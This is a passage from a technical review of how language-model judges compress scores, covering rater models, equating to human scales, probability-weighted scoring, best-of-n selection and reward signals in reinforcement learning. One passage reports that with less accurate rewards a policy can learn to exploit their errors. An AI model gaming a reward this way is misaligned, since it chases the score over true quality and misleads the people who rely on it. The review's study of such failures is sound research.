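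Slopes also change how much each rater's score counts. Suppose the same two raters score from 0 to 4. One answer gets a 4 from the first and a 2 from the second, and another answer gets the reverse. Both totals are 6, so the answers get equal estimates under the Rasch model. With slopes, the first answer has a weighted total of 4.68 and the second 3.36. Supporters of slopes see this as a strength, because the more discerning rater should count for more. The objection is that the weights come from the data, so adding or removing a judge can change which of two answers ranks higher even if nobody rescores either answer.

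The centrality weight, ω, lies between the two positions. Eckes and Jin place rater slopes outside the family of many-facet Rasch models but keep ω within it. Like a slope, ω makes the comparison of two raters depend on the quality of the answer, as with the expected scores of 0.30 and 3.70 against 0.95 and 3.05. But an answer's estimate still depends only on its total score, provided the same judges scored all the answers. ω also replaces the separate thresholds for each rater, which Rasch analysts already use, with a single number.

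The Rasch remedy is more practical for language model judges than for people. Jin and Eckes note that human central tendency resists training, and an examination board can't easily replace its raters. A developer can rewrite a prompt or change a judge in an afternoon and score the same answers again. Extra parameters are more useful when the scores can't be collected again, or when every available judge has the same fault and there are human-scored answers to measure it with.

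## Correcting compressed scores

A user who can't replace a judge that compresses its scores can still improve those scores. Rescaling them against human scores restores their level and some of their spread. When different raters scored different answers, a statistical model of the raters can also correct the ranking. If a single judge gave two answers the same score, neither method can use that judge's scores alone to distinguish them. The judge would have to give finer scores.

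### Three ways to map scores to a human scale

Testing organisations face a similar problem when two versions of an exam differ in difficulty. They solve it by equating, which means converting scores on one version to the scale of the other. A user can convert a judge's scores to the human scale in the same way, using anchor answers that humans have also scored.

- **Mean offset** adds the same number to every score, so that the judge's average matches the humans'.
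- **Linear equating** also matches the standard deviation: new score = human mean + (human standard deviation / judge's standard deviation) × (score − judge's mean).
- **Equipercentile equating** replaces each score with the human score that has the same percentile rank.

A mean offset corrects only severity or leniency. Linear equating also corrects compression that is uniform along the scale, and equipercentile equating can correct compression that varies along it. The more flexible methods need more anchors because a mean offset requires estimating one number, a linear mapping two, and an equipercentile mapping one for every score.

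The restricted judge from the earlier example shows the difference. The ten answers had reference scores from 1 to 5, two at each level, and the judge gave a 4 to the six weakest and a 5 to the four strongest. The 4s fill the lowest 60% of the judge's scores, so equipercentile equating places them at the midpoint of that range, the 30th percentile, where the reference score is 2. It places the 5s at the 80th percentile, on the border between reference scores of 4 and 5. In the table, the typical error is the square root of the average squared difference from the reference score.

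| Method | A 4 becomes | A 5 becomes | Standard deviation | Typical error | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 21 |
| Mean offset | 2.6 | 3.6 | 0.49 | 1.02 | 21 |
| Linear equating | 1.85 | 4.73 | 1.41 | 0.73 | 21 |
| Equipercentile equating | 2 | 4.5 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 21 |

All three methods reduce the error, and the last two restore most or all of the spread. None of them changes the number of ties.

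### The essay audit's test

*LLM Judges as Raters* tested these methods on the Brazilian ENEM essays, which have scores from 0 to 1000. Sunkavalli drew anchor essays at random, estimated each judge's correction from them, and measured the error on 400 other essays, repeating this 200 times. This part of the audit was exploratory and not pre-registered. The table shows the judges' average error with 100 anchors.

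| Correction | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Mean offset | 160 |
| Linear equating | 154 |
| Equipercentile equating | 178 |

The difference between the offset and linear equating was too small to distinguish from the variation between random draws. More anchors would barely have reduced the offset's error, which was 167 points with 10 anchors and 162 with 30. An offset estimated from n essays has a standard error of about 160/√n points, or 51 points with 10 essays and 16 with 100. Combining either figure with a remaining error of about 160 points reproduces the audit's results. This remaining error comes from the judges' disagreement with humans about particular essays, which an offset cannot remove.

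Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of equipercentile equating to overfitting, but there is a simpler explanation. If r is the correlation between judge and human scores and s is the standard deviation of the human scores, two standard formulas give the error that remains with unlimited anchors:

error after matching the human spread = s × √(2(1 − r))

error of a regression line = s × √(1 − r²)

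A regression line is the straight line that predicts human scores with the smallest squared error. With the audit's values of about 180 points for s and an average of .515 for r, the formulas give 177 and 154 points. The audit reported almost exactly 177 points for equipercentile equating, so the larger error comes mostly from matching the human spread. It reported 154 points for linear equating, which suggests that it fitted a regression line instead of matching the standard deviations.

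The distinction matters because regression also compresses scores. Its predictions have a standard deviation of r × s, here about 93 points, or roughly half that of the human scores. This shrinkage reduces the error on individual essays but makes very high and very low scores rarer than they should be. Regression therefore suits a user who wants the best guess for each essay, but one who wants the right share of essays above a high mark should match the spread instead.

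### What calibration leaves at the pass mark

Sunkavalli also set a pass mark of 600 points and examined Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges. Measured against the human scores, the uncorrected judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. An offset from 100 anchors cut the wrongly failed essays to 10% but raised the wrongly passed ones to 16%, leaving 26% misclassified. Linear equating gave the same result, and equipercentile equating misclassified 28%. Some of these errors may come from the human scores, but Sunkavalli still concludes that none of the audited judges is fit to make pass or fail decisions unassisted.

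On one set of English ASAP essays, scored from 1 to 6 with a pass mark of 4, the uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all essays, with a median of 66%. A trained human rater wrongly failed 4%. The judges and the trained rater were compared with the same second rater.

An offset works much better on group averages than on individual scores, because random disagreements about individual essays largely cancel out in a large group's average. Anchoring each version on 100 essays reduces the false 133-point drop between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to an expected 0.1 points, and to within 13 points either way in 95% of cases.

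Offsets work less well when a judge's error changes with essay quality, as it did on ASAP sets 1 and 7. Suppose a judge scores weak essays 1 point too low and strong essays 3 points too low. Adding 2 points to every score removes the average severity, but weak essays are now 1 point too high and strong ones 1 point too low, which is a centrality effect.

A mapping may also fail on a different kind of work. In the audit, the judges' severities shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores between the Brazilian and the English essays. The cause can't be isolated because the two collections differ in language, rubric and type of writing, but a school should not reuse an offset from one examination in another.

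### Why rescaling cannot break ties

A mapping receives only the judge's score, so two answers that both scored 8 get the same new value. If the mapping is also strictly increasing, meaning that a higher score always becomes a higher new score, it also preserves the order of answers with different scores. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* proves this and concludes that calibration can correct the level of scores but not the choice of the best answer.

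The paper also tested the point on five judges, using isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing curve to the human scores. On average, calibration raised the correlation with the reference scores by 23% but changed the benefit of letting the judge choose among several answers by only −0.3%. The correlation could rise because rescaling the judge's scores can make their relationship to the reference scores more linear without reordering them. Isotonic curves can also have flat stretches, which create new ties.

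Extra information about the answers can break ties, but not necessarily in favour of the better answer. When the calibration also used each answer's length, the benefit of choosing by score rose by 2.6%, but agreement with the reference on untied pairs fell by 3.7%.

### Adjusting the ratings of news summaries

Rescaling treats every score from one rater alike and doesn't account for which answers the other raters scored. A rater model also uses that information. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied one to the 15 raters' scores discussed earlier, from OpenAI's 2020 research on summarisation. The raters had scored news summaries for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including people, a baseline that copied the first three sentences, and models trained in different ways. Developers had used human feedback to train some of the models to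 produce summaries that people prefer.

Their version of the many-facet Rasch model gives each rater a severity and a separate set of thresholds:

ln( Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁ ) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τⱼₖ

T5, a model trained on example summaries, had the highest raw average. Another model trained the same way came second, and the larger of two models trained with human feedback came third. After adjustment, both human-feedback models ranked above every other model and above the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the larger model's rise to the raters who scored it, several of whom were severe. One of them, Rater 10, also showed strong central tendency.

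Correcting for severity alone would not have removed Rater 10's central tendency. On the 0 to 4 scale in the earlier example, the central rater overrates a weak answer by 0.65 points and underrates a strong one by the same amount. No single severity value can correct both errors, so a strong model that such a rater scores often will still look worse than it is. The separate thresholds let the rater-effect model correct both.

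The new ranking is still uncertain. Most raters scored the summaries from all 19 sources for each article they handled, so a harsh rater would have lowered all the sources' scores together. Differences in who scored which source can therefore explain only part of the change. Moving from raw scores to logits, which stretches the crowded top of the scale, probably explains another part. A statistical model with no rater terms had already lifted the larger human-feedback model from third to second among the language models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, who describe the work as a proof of concept, also had to fit each source separately because a joint model could not be estimated. Each fit has its own zero and unit, which makes averages from different fits hard to compare.

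The study corrected scores from human raters, but the same model applies to language model judges. The correction changes the ranking less when every judge scores every answer.

### The Bridge framework

Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, link a judge to human raters directly. Their framework, Bridge, assumes that humans score an answer according to a latent score H and the judge according to a related latent score J:

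J = β × H + γ × X

X stands for measurable features of the answer, such as its length, and γ for how much each feature moves the judge away from human opinion. If β is 0.5, the judge's latent scores are half as far apart as the humans', and dividing by β restores the distances. Humans and the judge also have separate sets of cutoffs, which determine how a latent score becomes a score on the scale:

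P(human score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(H − aₖ)))

P(judge's score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(J − bₖ)))

Compression can appear in β or in the cutoffs. A judge that confidently gives an 8 to nearly everything may have a high β, but its cutoffs on either side of 8 will be far apart.

H and J are unobserved, so Bridge takes the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score and finds the values of J and the cutoffs bₖ that best reproduce these probabilities. An ordinary regression on a small set of human scores then estimates β, γ and the human cutoffs. Two answers with the same most probable score can get different corrected values if their probabilities differ, whereas rescaling the final scores would give both answers the same value.

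Polo and colleagues tested six judges on five-level ratings of model answers and on users' choices between two answers. With 20 to 320 human labels and no features in X, Bridge's predictions were more accurate and better calibrated than the judges' raw probabilities on both sets. Better calibrated means that scores given a 70% probability occurred closer to 70% of the time. On the ratings, Bridge also did better than an ordinary logistic regression.

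Without features, Bridge cannot change the order of the judge's latent scores, because dividing every J by the same positive β preserves that order. These improvements therefore come from translating the judge's scale into the human one. Adding features can change the order. On the five-level ratings, for example, all six judges undervalued long answers compared with humans. An answer one standard deviation longer had a latent score 0.39 to 0.83 lower than its human score implied, so correcting for length can lift a long answer above a short one. The corrections depend on the model being right. If the analyst leaves out a feature that matters, its effect may end up in the estimates for the others.

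### The UK AI Security Institute's regression framework

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a more general regression framework, which the UK AI Security Institute developed for evaluating language models. Its purpose is to measure a judge's bias in the same analysis that compares the models being judged. For scores on an ordered scale, the basic version is:

ln( P(score ≤ k) / P(score > k) ) = cₖ − λ

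λ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

Here λ is a position on the latent scale and cₖ are the cutoffs between scores. The grader variable is +1 for the judge and −1 for the human, so the judge's leniency relative to the human is 2β₁. The model variable is +1 for one of the two models being compared and −1 for the other. Other terms can represent individual graders, questions or answer length.

Dubois and colleagues used only simulated data, so their results show what the method can recover, not how real judges behave. In one example, the graders agreed less than expected by chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha below zero. Alpha rose substantially after Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's estimated leniency or severity, so most of the disagreement had come from differences in how harshly the graders scored rather than from random error.

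Like the basic many-facet Rasch model, the basic framework cannot correct compression, because all graders share the same cutoffs. Compression may also be mistaken for self-preference. To detect judges that favour their own model family, the framework adds a term for each combination of grader and model. A judge that compresses scores towards the middle of the scale raises the scores of a weak model and lowers those of a strong one, so if the weak model belongs to the judge's own family, the added terms will make it appear to favour that family. Giving each grader its own cutoffs, as Bridge does for humans and judges, would help to distinguish compression from self-preference.

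### Averaging over the score probabilities

A user who wants to separate tied answers needs more information from the judge. Scored examples in the prompt can help, as they did at the top of the clock-drawing scale, and asking the judge to compare answers side by side removes most ties. A third option is to leave the prompt alone and use the probabilities that the judge assigns to each score before it writes one:

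score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + K × P(K)

Yang Liu and colleagues popularised this method in 2023 with G-Eval, a procedure for scoring generated text with GPT-4. They recommended the average but did not compare it with the single most probable score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* made that comparison and found the average more accurate in most cases. Its analysis of ties shows why. People had already marked one answer in each pair as better, and the judges then scored each answer separately on a nine-point scale, without first writing any reasoning.

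| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied on the most probable score | 17% | 35% |
| Accuracy of the average on those tied pairs | 72% | 69% |
| Overall accuracy of the most probable score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Overall accuracy of the average | 88.0% | 79.3% |

A coin toss would be right on half of the tied pairs. For GPT-4o, 17% of the pairs are tied and the average is right on 72% of them, 22 points better than a coin toss. This accounts for 0.17 × 22, or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. The average therefore helps almost entirely by breaking ties, which it does correctly more than two thirds of the time.

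Asking for scores on a longer scale is a poor substitute. With 99 points instead of nine, the share of tied pairs fell to 24% for Llama but rose to 20% for GPT-4o. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) explains this by calculating how many equally used scores would produce as many ties as a judge does. For three judges that always output the most probable score, a scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 10 such scores, compared with 3 or 4 for a scale from 1 to 5. The judges mostly gave multiples of five.

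Later studies mostly support averaging. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods across 30 combinations of data set and small open model, on scales ending at 3, 5, 7, 10 and 100. The average agreed better with human rankings in most cases, and each of the five scales was best at least once. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which uses a judge to produce training data, tested Qwen3 235B. Averaging raised the model's result on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for scoring answers, from 0.698 to 0.744. On a second benchmark, agreement with individual human choices rose from 60.4% to 62.7%, but the rank correlation with human annotations fell from 0.70 to 0.67.

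The same idea works for yes-or-no verdicts. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An answer with a 95% chance of "yes" then ranks above one with a 55% chance, even though both verdicts are "yes".

Written reasoning reduces the benefit of averaging over score probabilities. When GPT-4o explained itself before scoring, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%, because the explanation had already determined the score. The accuracy of the average fell from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama but by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o, so a user who needs explanations may lose little accuracy with a strong judge.

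Averaging does not undo central tendency, and it makes the extreme scores harder to reach. A user who needs both fine distinctions and scores at the right level should therefore average first, which separates tied answers, and then map the averages to the human scale, which can stretch the differences between those answers.

The main practical obstacle is access to the necessary probabilities. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in language models, excluded several commercial models as judges because their interfaces do not provide these probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* used a commercial interface that returns only the 20 most probable tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time). Twenty tokens are enough for a five-point scale but may miss some scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

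### Repeated calls

Without access to the probabilities, a user can run the judge several times with random sampling and average the scores. This estimates the same probability-weighted average, but a precise estimate takes many calls. In the earlier example, two answers both had 4 as their most probable score but had averages of 4.1 and 3.7. With three calls per answer, the standard error of the difference is 0.55, which is larger than the 0.4 gap. With 50 calls, it falls to 0.13. Polo and colleagues used 50 calls for the judges that reasoned before scoring. At a temperature of zero, repetition adds little or nothing.

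A judge's score differs from the human score because of the judge's general severity, its consistent disagreement with humans about the particular answer, and random variation between calls. Averaging k calls divides the variance of the random part by k but leaves the other two unchanged, so it does not remove bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the random part had an average standard deviation of only 43 points, and much of it came from the sampling temperature Sunkavalli chose.

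Averaging repeated calls does little to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.6's error. The average of three calls had a typical error of 243 points on the ENEM essays. If the model's random variation was close to the panel average, a single call would have had an error of about 246 points, and an unlimited number of calls about 242. Correcting for its average severity of 189 points would have reduced the error to about 153. Repeated calls don't correct compression either. If a judge gives strong essays 800 points on average when they deserve 900, their scores will still average about 800 however many times the judge is called.

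### Scoring one criterion at a time

A total over several criteria can take more values than a single score. Five criteria scored from 0 to 4 allow 21 totals. But if halo makes the judge give the same score on every criterion, only 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 occur, and the total is no finer than one overall score. Asking about each criterion in a separate call may help to distinguish between answers by reducing halo. In the essay audit, it roughly halved the halo among the six judges that Sunkavalli tested.

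Totals that distinguish more answers may still be less widely spread, and so look more compressed. If five criteria each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at .8, their total has a standard deviation of 4.6. If scoring each criterion in a separate call reduces the correlation to .5, the total's standard deviation falls to 3.9, because high scores on one criterion coincide less often with high scores on the others. The audit tested the effect of separate calls on halo, so its results do not show whether the totals also came closer to the human scores.

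## Compressed scores as rewards and in choosing the best answer

People often use a judge to score several answers to one prompt and keep the best, and developers train models on such scores. Both uses depend on score differences between answers to the same prompt. These differences are often much smaller than those between prompts, so a judge can miss most of them and its scores can still correlate reasonably well with reference scores over a whole data set.

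### Keeping the best of four answers

In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers to a prompt, a judge scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. If several answers share that score, the software picks one of them at random. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that recognises the first one delivers 0.90. A judge that gives all four the same score delivers 0.74 on average, which is no better than choosing without a judge. The captured gain expresses how far a judge gets between these two results:

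captured gain = (quality of the judge's choice − average quality) / (quality of the best answer − average quality)

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (March 2026), Eddie Landesberg tested a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of them, one under different instructions, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote the fourth. The judge, which the paper identifies as GPT-5, could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values.

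| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the reference over all answers | .47 |
| Correlation within prompts | .27 |
| Pairs of answers tied on the judge's score | 66.5% |
| Pairs tied on the reference score | 16.1% |
| Prompts where the judge chose the best answer | 31.6% |
| Captured gain | 21.0% |

A random choice among four answers would be right about 25% of the time, so the judge added little. The overall correlation hides this because 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts. The overall correlation splits into two parts:

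overall correlation = between-prompt correlation × √(0.74 × 0.81) + within-prompt correlation × √(0.26 × 0.19)

With a within-prompt correlation of .27, the second part is only .06. A judge that could not distinguish between answers to the same prompt could therefore still have reached an overall correlation of .41.

Each prompt also had a deliberately bad fifth answer. Including it raised the overall correlation to .82 and the captured gain to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the other four. A test of a judge is therefore informative only if the test answers are as similar to one another as those the judge will later choose between.

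### Comparing answers side by side

Landesberg also had the judge directly compare the two answers in each of 7,000 pairs that already had pointwise scores. The instructions allowed a tie only if the answers were indistinguishable.

| | Separate scores | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
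| Captured gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The separate scores tied in 3,662 pairs where one answer had a higher reference score. Comparing the answers side by side produced a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an overall accuracy of 78.5%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Accuracy rose from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. The captured gains are not directly comparable with the earlier 21.0%, because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four and because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

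A judge can also avoid ties by picking a winner when neither answer is better. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, built 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. Llama 3.1 8B declared a winner every time, and in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position in both orders, whichever answer was there. Qwen2.5 32B declared a winner in 25.8% of its verdicts. A stricter prompt reduced that to zero, but the judge then detected the smallest real difference in quality 50% of the time, down from 94%.

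Side-by-side judging did worse than separate scores when Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers. The captured gain was 12.3% versus 26.2% for separate scores with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% versus 79.8% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. In another analysis of 3,741 prompts, nearly all of which had results for only some of the pairs, side-by-side judging raised the captured gain from 20.7% to 51.3%. The benefit therefore depends on the judge and on how the comparisons are combined.

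### How much of the loss comes from ties

Landesberg argues that coarse scores are only part of the problem, because rounding the judge's scores to 20 levels left the captured gain at 20.7%. This test is weak because the scores already had only about 20 values, so rounding could change almost nothing.

In a more informative simulation, with a fixed amount of noise, the captured gain was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Using 20 levels therefore does little harm if a judge spreads its scores over them. The real judge, however, gave the same score to most answers to the same prompt, so the number of values it used overall is a poor measure of its reward resolution (how finely its scores separate answers to one prompt).

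Better evidence for Landesberg's conclusion comes from a comparison of five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Tied pairs | Captured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | .47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

The last four judges gave tied scores to similar shares of pairs, but their captured gains ranged from 18.6% to 47.7%. They differed mainly in how often they were right when they gave different scores.

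The captured gain in the table is close to the within-prompt correlation, as a simple model predicts. The model assumes that scores and qualities both follow bell curves and never tie. An answer that scores s standard deviations above the prompt's average has an expected quality r × s standard deviations above average, where r is the within-prompt correlation. The highest score is on average as many standard deviations above the mean as the highest quality, so the captured gain equals r. For the main judge, the model predicts a captured gain of 27%, but the observed gain is 21.0%. Landesberg attributes the difference to ties and other departures from the model. Ties probably reduce the captured gain by more than those six points, because they also lower the correlation.

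### Who decided which answer was best

The reference scores in the main test came with an existing data release, and Landesberg doesn't say who or what produced them. They appear to come from *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used the same five sources of answers on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5 supplied the reference scores there, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. If these are the same scores, no human decided which answers were best.

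This also raises doubt about which model was the main judge. The two papers name the same version of GPT-5, whose scores should correlate with its own earlier scores at more than .47. GPT-5.2 reached .87 against the same reference. In a separate test against GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1-nano had correlations of .49 overall and .29 within prompts, almost the same as the main judge's. The main scores may therefore have come from GPT-4.1-nano, though neither paper confirms this or rules it out. In that case, the side-by-side test compared a weak model's scores with a strong model's choices, and some of the rise from 21.1% to 61.2% came from using a better model.

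Model judges can also look more accurate when the reference scores come from another model rather than from humans. Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement among four automated judges, three of them language models and one a classifier. On an AI assistant's replies, the judges' average weighted kappa was .66 with one another but only .31 with human labels. The judges also agreed more with one another than with humans on the other six sets of work with ordered quality levels. The captured gains might therefore be lower if measured against human choices.

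One of Landesberg's tests avoids this problem because it uses 512 mathematics questions whose answers are known to be right or wrong. The correlation was .38 overall and .30 within prompts, and the captured gain was 30%. Selection can therefore be weak even without model-made references.

### How rewards become a training signal

Landesberg did not train any models, but reinforcement learning relies on the same comparisons. The model in training, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. A judge or another scorer gives each answer a reward, and the algorithm makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. In a widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the size of the push depends on each answer's advantage. *FairJudge* (2026) gives the formula:

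advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the judge gives each a 7. Every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the rewards even if the answers differ greatly in quality. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

Now suppose one of the eight answers gets an 8 and the rest get a 7. The mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each 7 has an advantage of −0.38 and the 8 has an advantage of +2.65. The judge may have been about equally likely to give a 7 or an 8 to every answer, with only one happening to get the higher score. The advantages would be the same if seven answers had scored 2 and one had scored 10, so a chance difference in rounding influences the policy as much as a large difference in quality.

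### Shrinkage cancels but noise grows

Dividing by the standard deviation makes exact linear shrinkage as harmless here as it is for ranking. Rewards between 0.8 and 0.9 produce the same advantages as rewards with the same pattern between 0 and 1.

As with ranking, noise that does not shrink with the rewards removes this protection. Suppose the quality of the answers in a group has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Noise then makes up 20% of the variance in the rewards. If the judge shrinks the quality differences to 40% of their original size but the noise stays the same, noise makes up 61% of the variance. Dividing by the standard deviation restores the advantages to their usual size, so the policy changes as much as before, but mostly in response to noise.

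Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, call this problem discriminative collapse. As a policy improves, its answers become more alike, and a judge's rewards gather in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In one example from training, repeated scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers in the group. The example shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. Some of the narrowing is range restriction in the sample. The later answers really are more alike, so even a judge without compression would have smaller quality differences to distinguish from its noise.

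### Why accurate rewards can teach slowly

Some algorithms, such as RLOO, do not divide by the group's standard deviation. RLOO compares each reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Halving all the reward differences then halves their effect on the policy, so compression slows learning even without noise or ties.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general result of this kind. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards over the answers a policy is likely to write to a prompt. The time training needs to raise average quality by a fixed amount has a lower bound that grows as this variance falls:

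minimum time ∝ (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Shrinking all reward differences to 40% of their original size reduces the variance to 16% and raises the minimum time by 84%. The formula gives only a lower bound, so the actual slowdown can be larger. The proof assumes exact updates in very small steps and does not include GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

A reward can rank every answer correctly and still have low variance if the only large differences in score involve answers that the policy almost never writes. For example, a judge might score everything a good policy writes between 7.9 and 8.1 and give scores below 5 only to gibberish. The same judge could work well for training a weak policy, because that policy's answers would get a wider range of scores.

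Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained five less accurate reward models on its preferences and made a compressed version of ArmoRM's own reward, which kept the ranking but reduced the differences between scores. All seven rewards were on a common scale, and the table shows four of them.

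| Reward | Reward variance | Pairs of the policy's answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model with the highest variance | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained model with the lowest variance | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the trained reward models worked better than the true reward. Across the five trained reward models and the compressed reward, the increase in true quality after one epoch correlated at .83 with reward variance and at −.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is not a general rule, because it depends partly on including the compressed reward, which was built to be accurate.

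High variance does not make a reward good, either. When training continued long enough, true quality stopped rising sooner with the less accurate rewards, and it could fall as the policy learned to exploit their errors. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward but not the largest increase in true quality.

This is the most direct measurement of what compression does in training, since the compressed and uncompressed rewards ranked the answers identically. The result doesn't establish the same harm for GRPO, where dividing by the standard deviation cancels uniform shrinkage within each group. In best-of-n selection, the compressed reward would do no harm, because the highest-scoring answer is always the best one when a reward ranks every answer correctly.

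### When every answer in a group has the same reward

Rescaling cannot help when all the rewards in a group are equal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO published in 2025, discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and tries more prompts until it has enough groups with mixed results. The discarded groups carried no signal, but generating extra answers to replace them takes computing time. With a coarse judge, such a filter would discard a group of eight 7s but keep a group of seven 7s and one 8, so groups whose scores differ only because of rounding could make up a larger share of those that remain.

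Another solution is to add a finer reward. *ARBOR* (2026) trains search agents, whose basic reward depends on how well the final answer matches the correct one. Adding rubric scores produced unequal rewards in 32–42% of the groups of attempts that had all matched equally well. The effect was greatest among groups in which every attempt had failed completely, where the number of tied groups fell by 54–61%. These figures don't measure how often the better attempt got the higher reward.

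A judge's scores do not always provide this finer reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains models to write plans for solving problems, combines a score for each plan with a test of whether the plan leads to a correct solution. It proves that if a judge gives every plan for a problem the same score, the judge adds nothing to the ranking of those plans. The paper uses this result to explain why a prompted judge was a weak substitute for a reward model trained to compare plans for the same problem.

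*QUEST* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, got many tied rewards, first near the top of the scale and then at the bottom. Its judge initially marked each rubric criterion as unsatisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied, and about half of the reports got nearly full marks. The developers then had the judge compare each report with one by a stronger model, which won almost every time, so nearly all the rewards were zero. Side-by-side judging therefore gives a useful signal only if the model being trained sometimes wins.

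*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to prevent ties through reward design. Its first requirement is that rewards differ whenever answers differ in quality. The judge checks each criterion in a separate call, and the reward keeps partial credit instead of reducing it to pass or fail.

### Finer rewards in training

Several experiments have tested whether finer rewards produce better models, but each also changed something else. In *Judging the Judges* (the October 2026 paper on rubric rewards, not the 2024 study of leniency), researchers at UC Berkeley trained Qwen3 4B on medical questions with GRPO. The model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, rose from .257 before training to between .296 and .339 after, depending on which of five judges supplied the rewards.

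The researchers also combined pairs of judges, giving more weight to the more confident one. To make the rewards finer, they averaged each judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. When the two judges strongly disagreed on an answer, some versions replaced its reward with the average reward of the others in its group. This made the answer's advantage zero, which removed its influence.

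| Source of the rewards | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 alone | .338 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | .307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring disagreements | .347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, finer rewards | .330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, finer rewards and ignoring disagreements | .364 |

The finer rewards alone did not beat the better of the two judges. Ignoring disagreements helped both pairs, which suggests that unreliable differences between rewards did more harm than missing ones. The test of resolution is imperfect because the ordinary ratings used a ten-point scale and the probability-weighted ones a five-point scale. The best result may also be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers. On science questions with fixed answers, which need no judge, the best combination scored .412, compared with .406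 for the best single judge.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) address ties in rubric totals in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. If all criteria carry equal points, two answers that each meet six of ten criteria get the same reward, even if one meets the six hardest and the other the six easiest. Yazdani and colleagues instead estimate each answer's quality from the full pattern of verdicts. A network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the criterion's text, and training updates these predictions as the policy changes.

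In a Rasch model, the total contains all the information about quality, so the model could not break these ties. Yazdani and colleagues replace its logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same shape but makes the estimate depend on which criteria an answer met. With equal discriminations, this separated 83.3% of tied pairs on medical questions and 39.3% on science questions. Both models use the same verdicts, so these distinctions come from an assumption about the curve, and a higher estimate does not prove that an answer is better.

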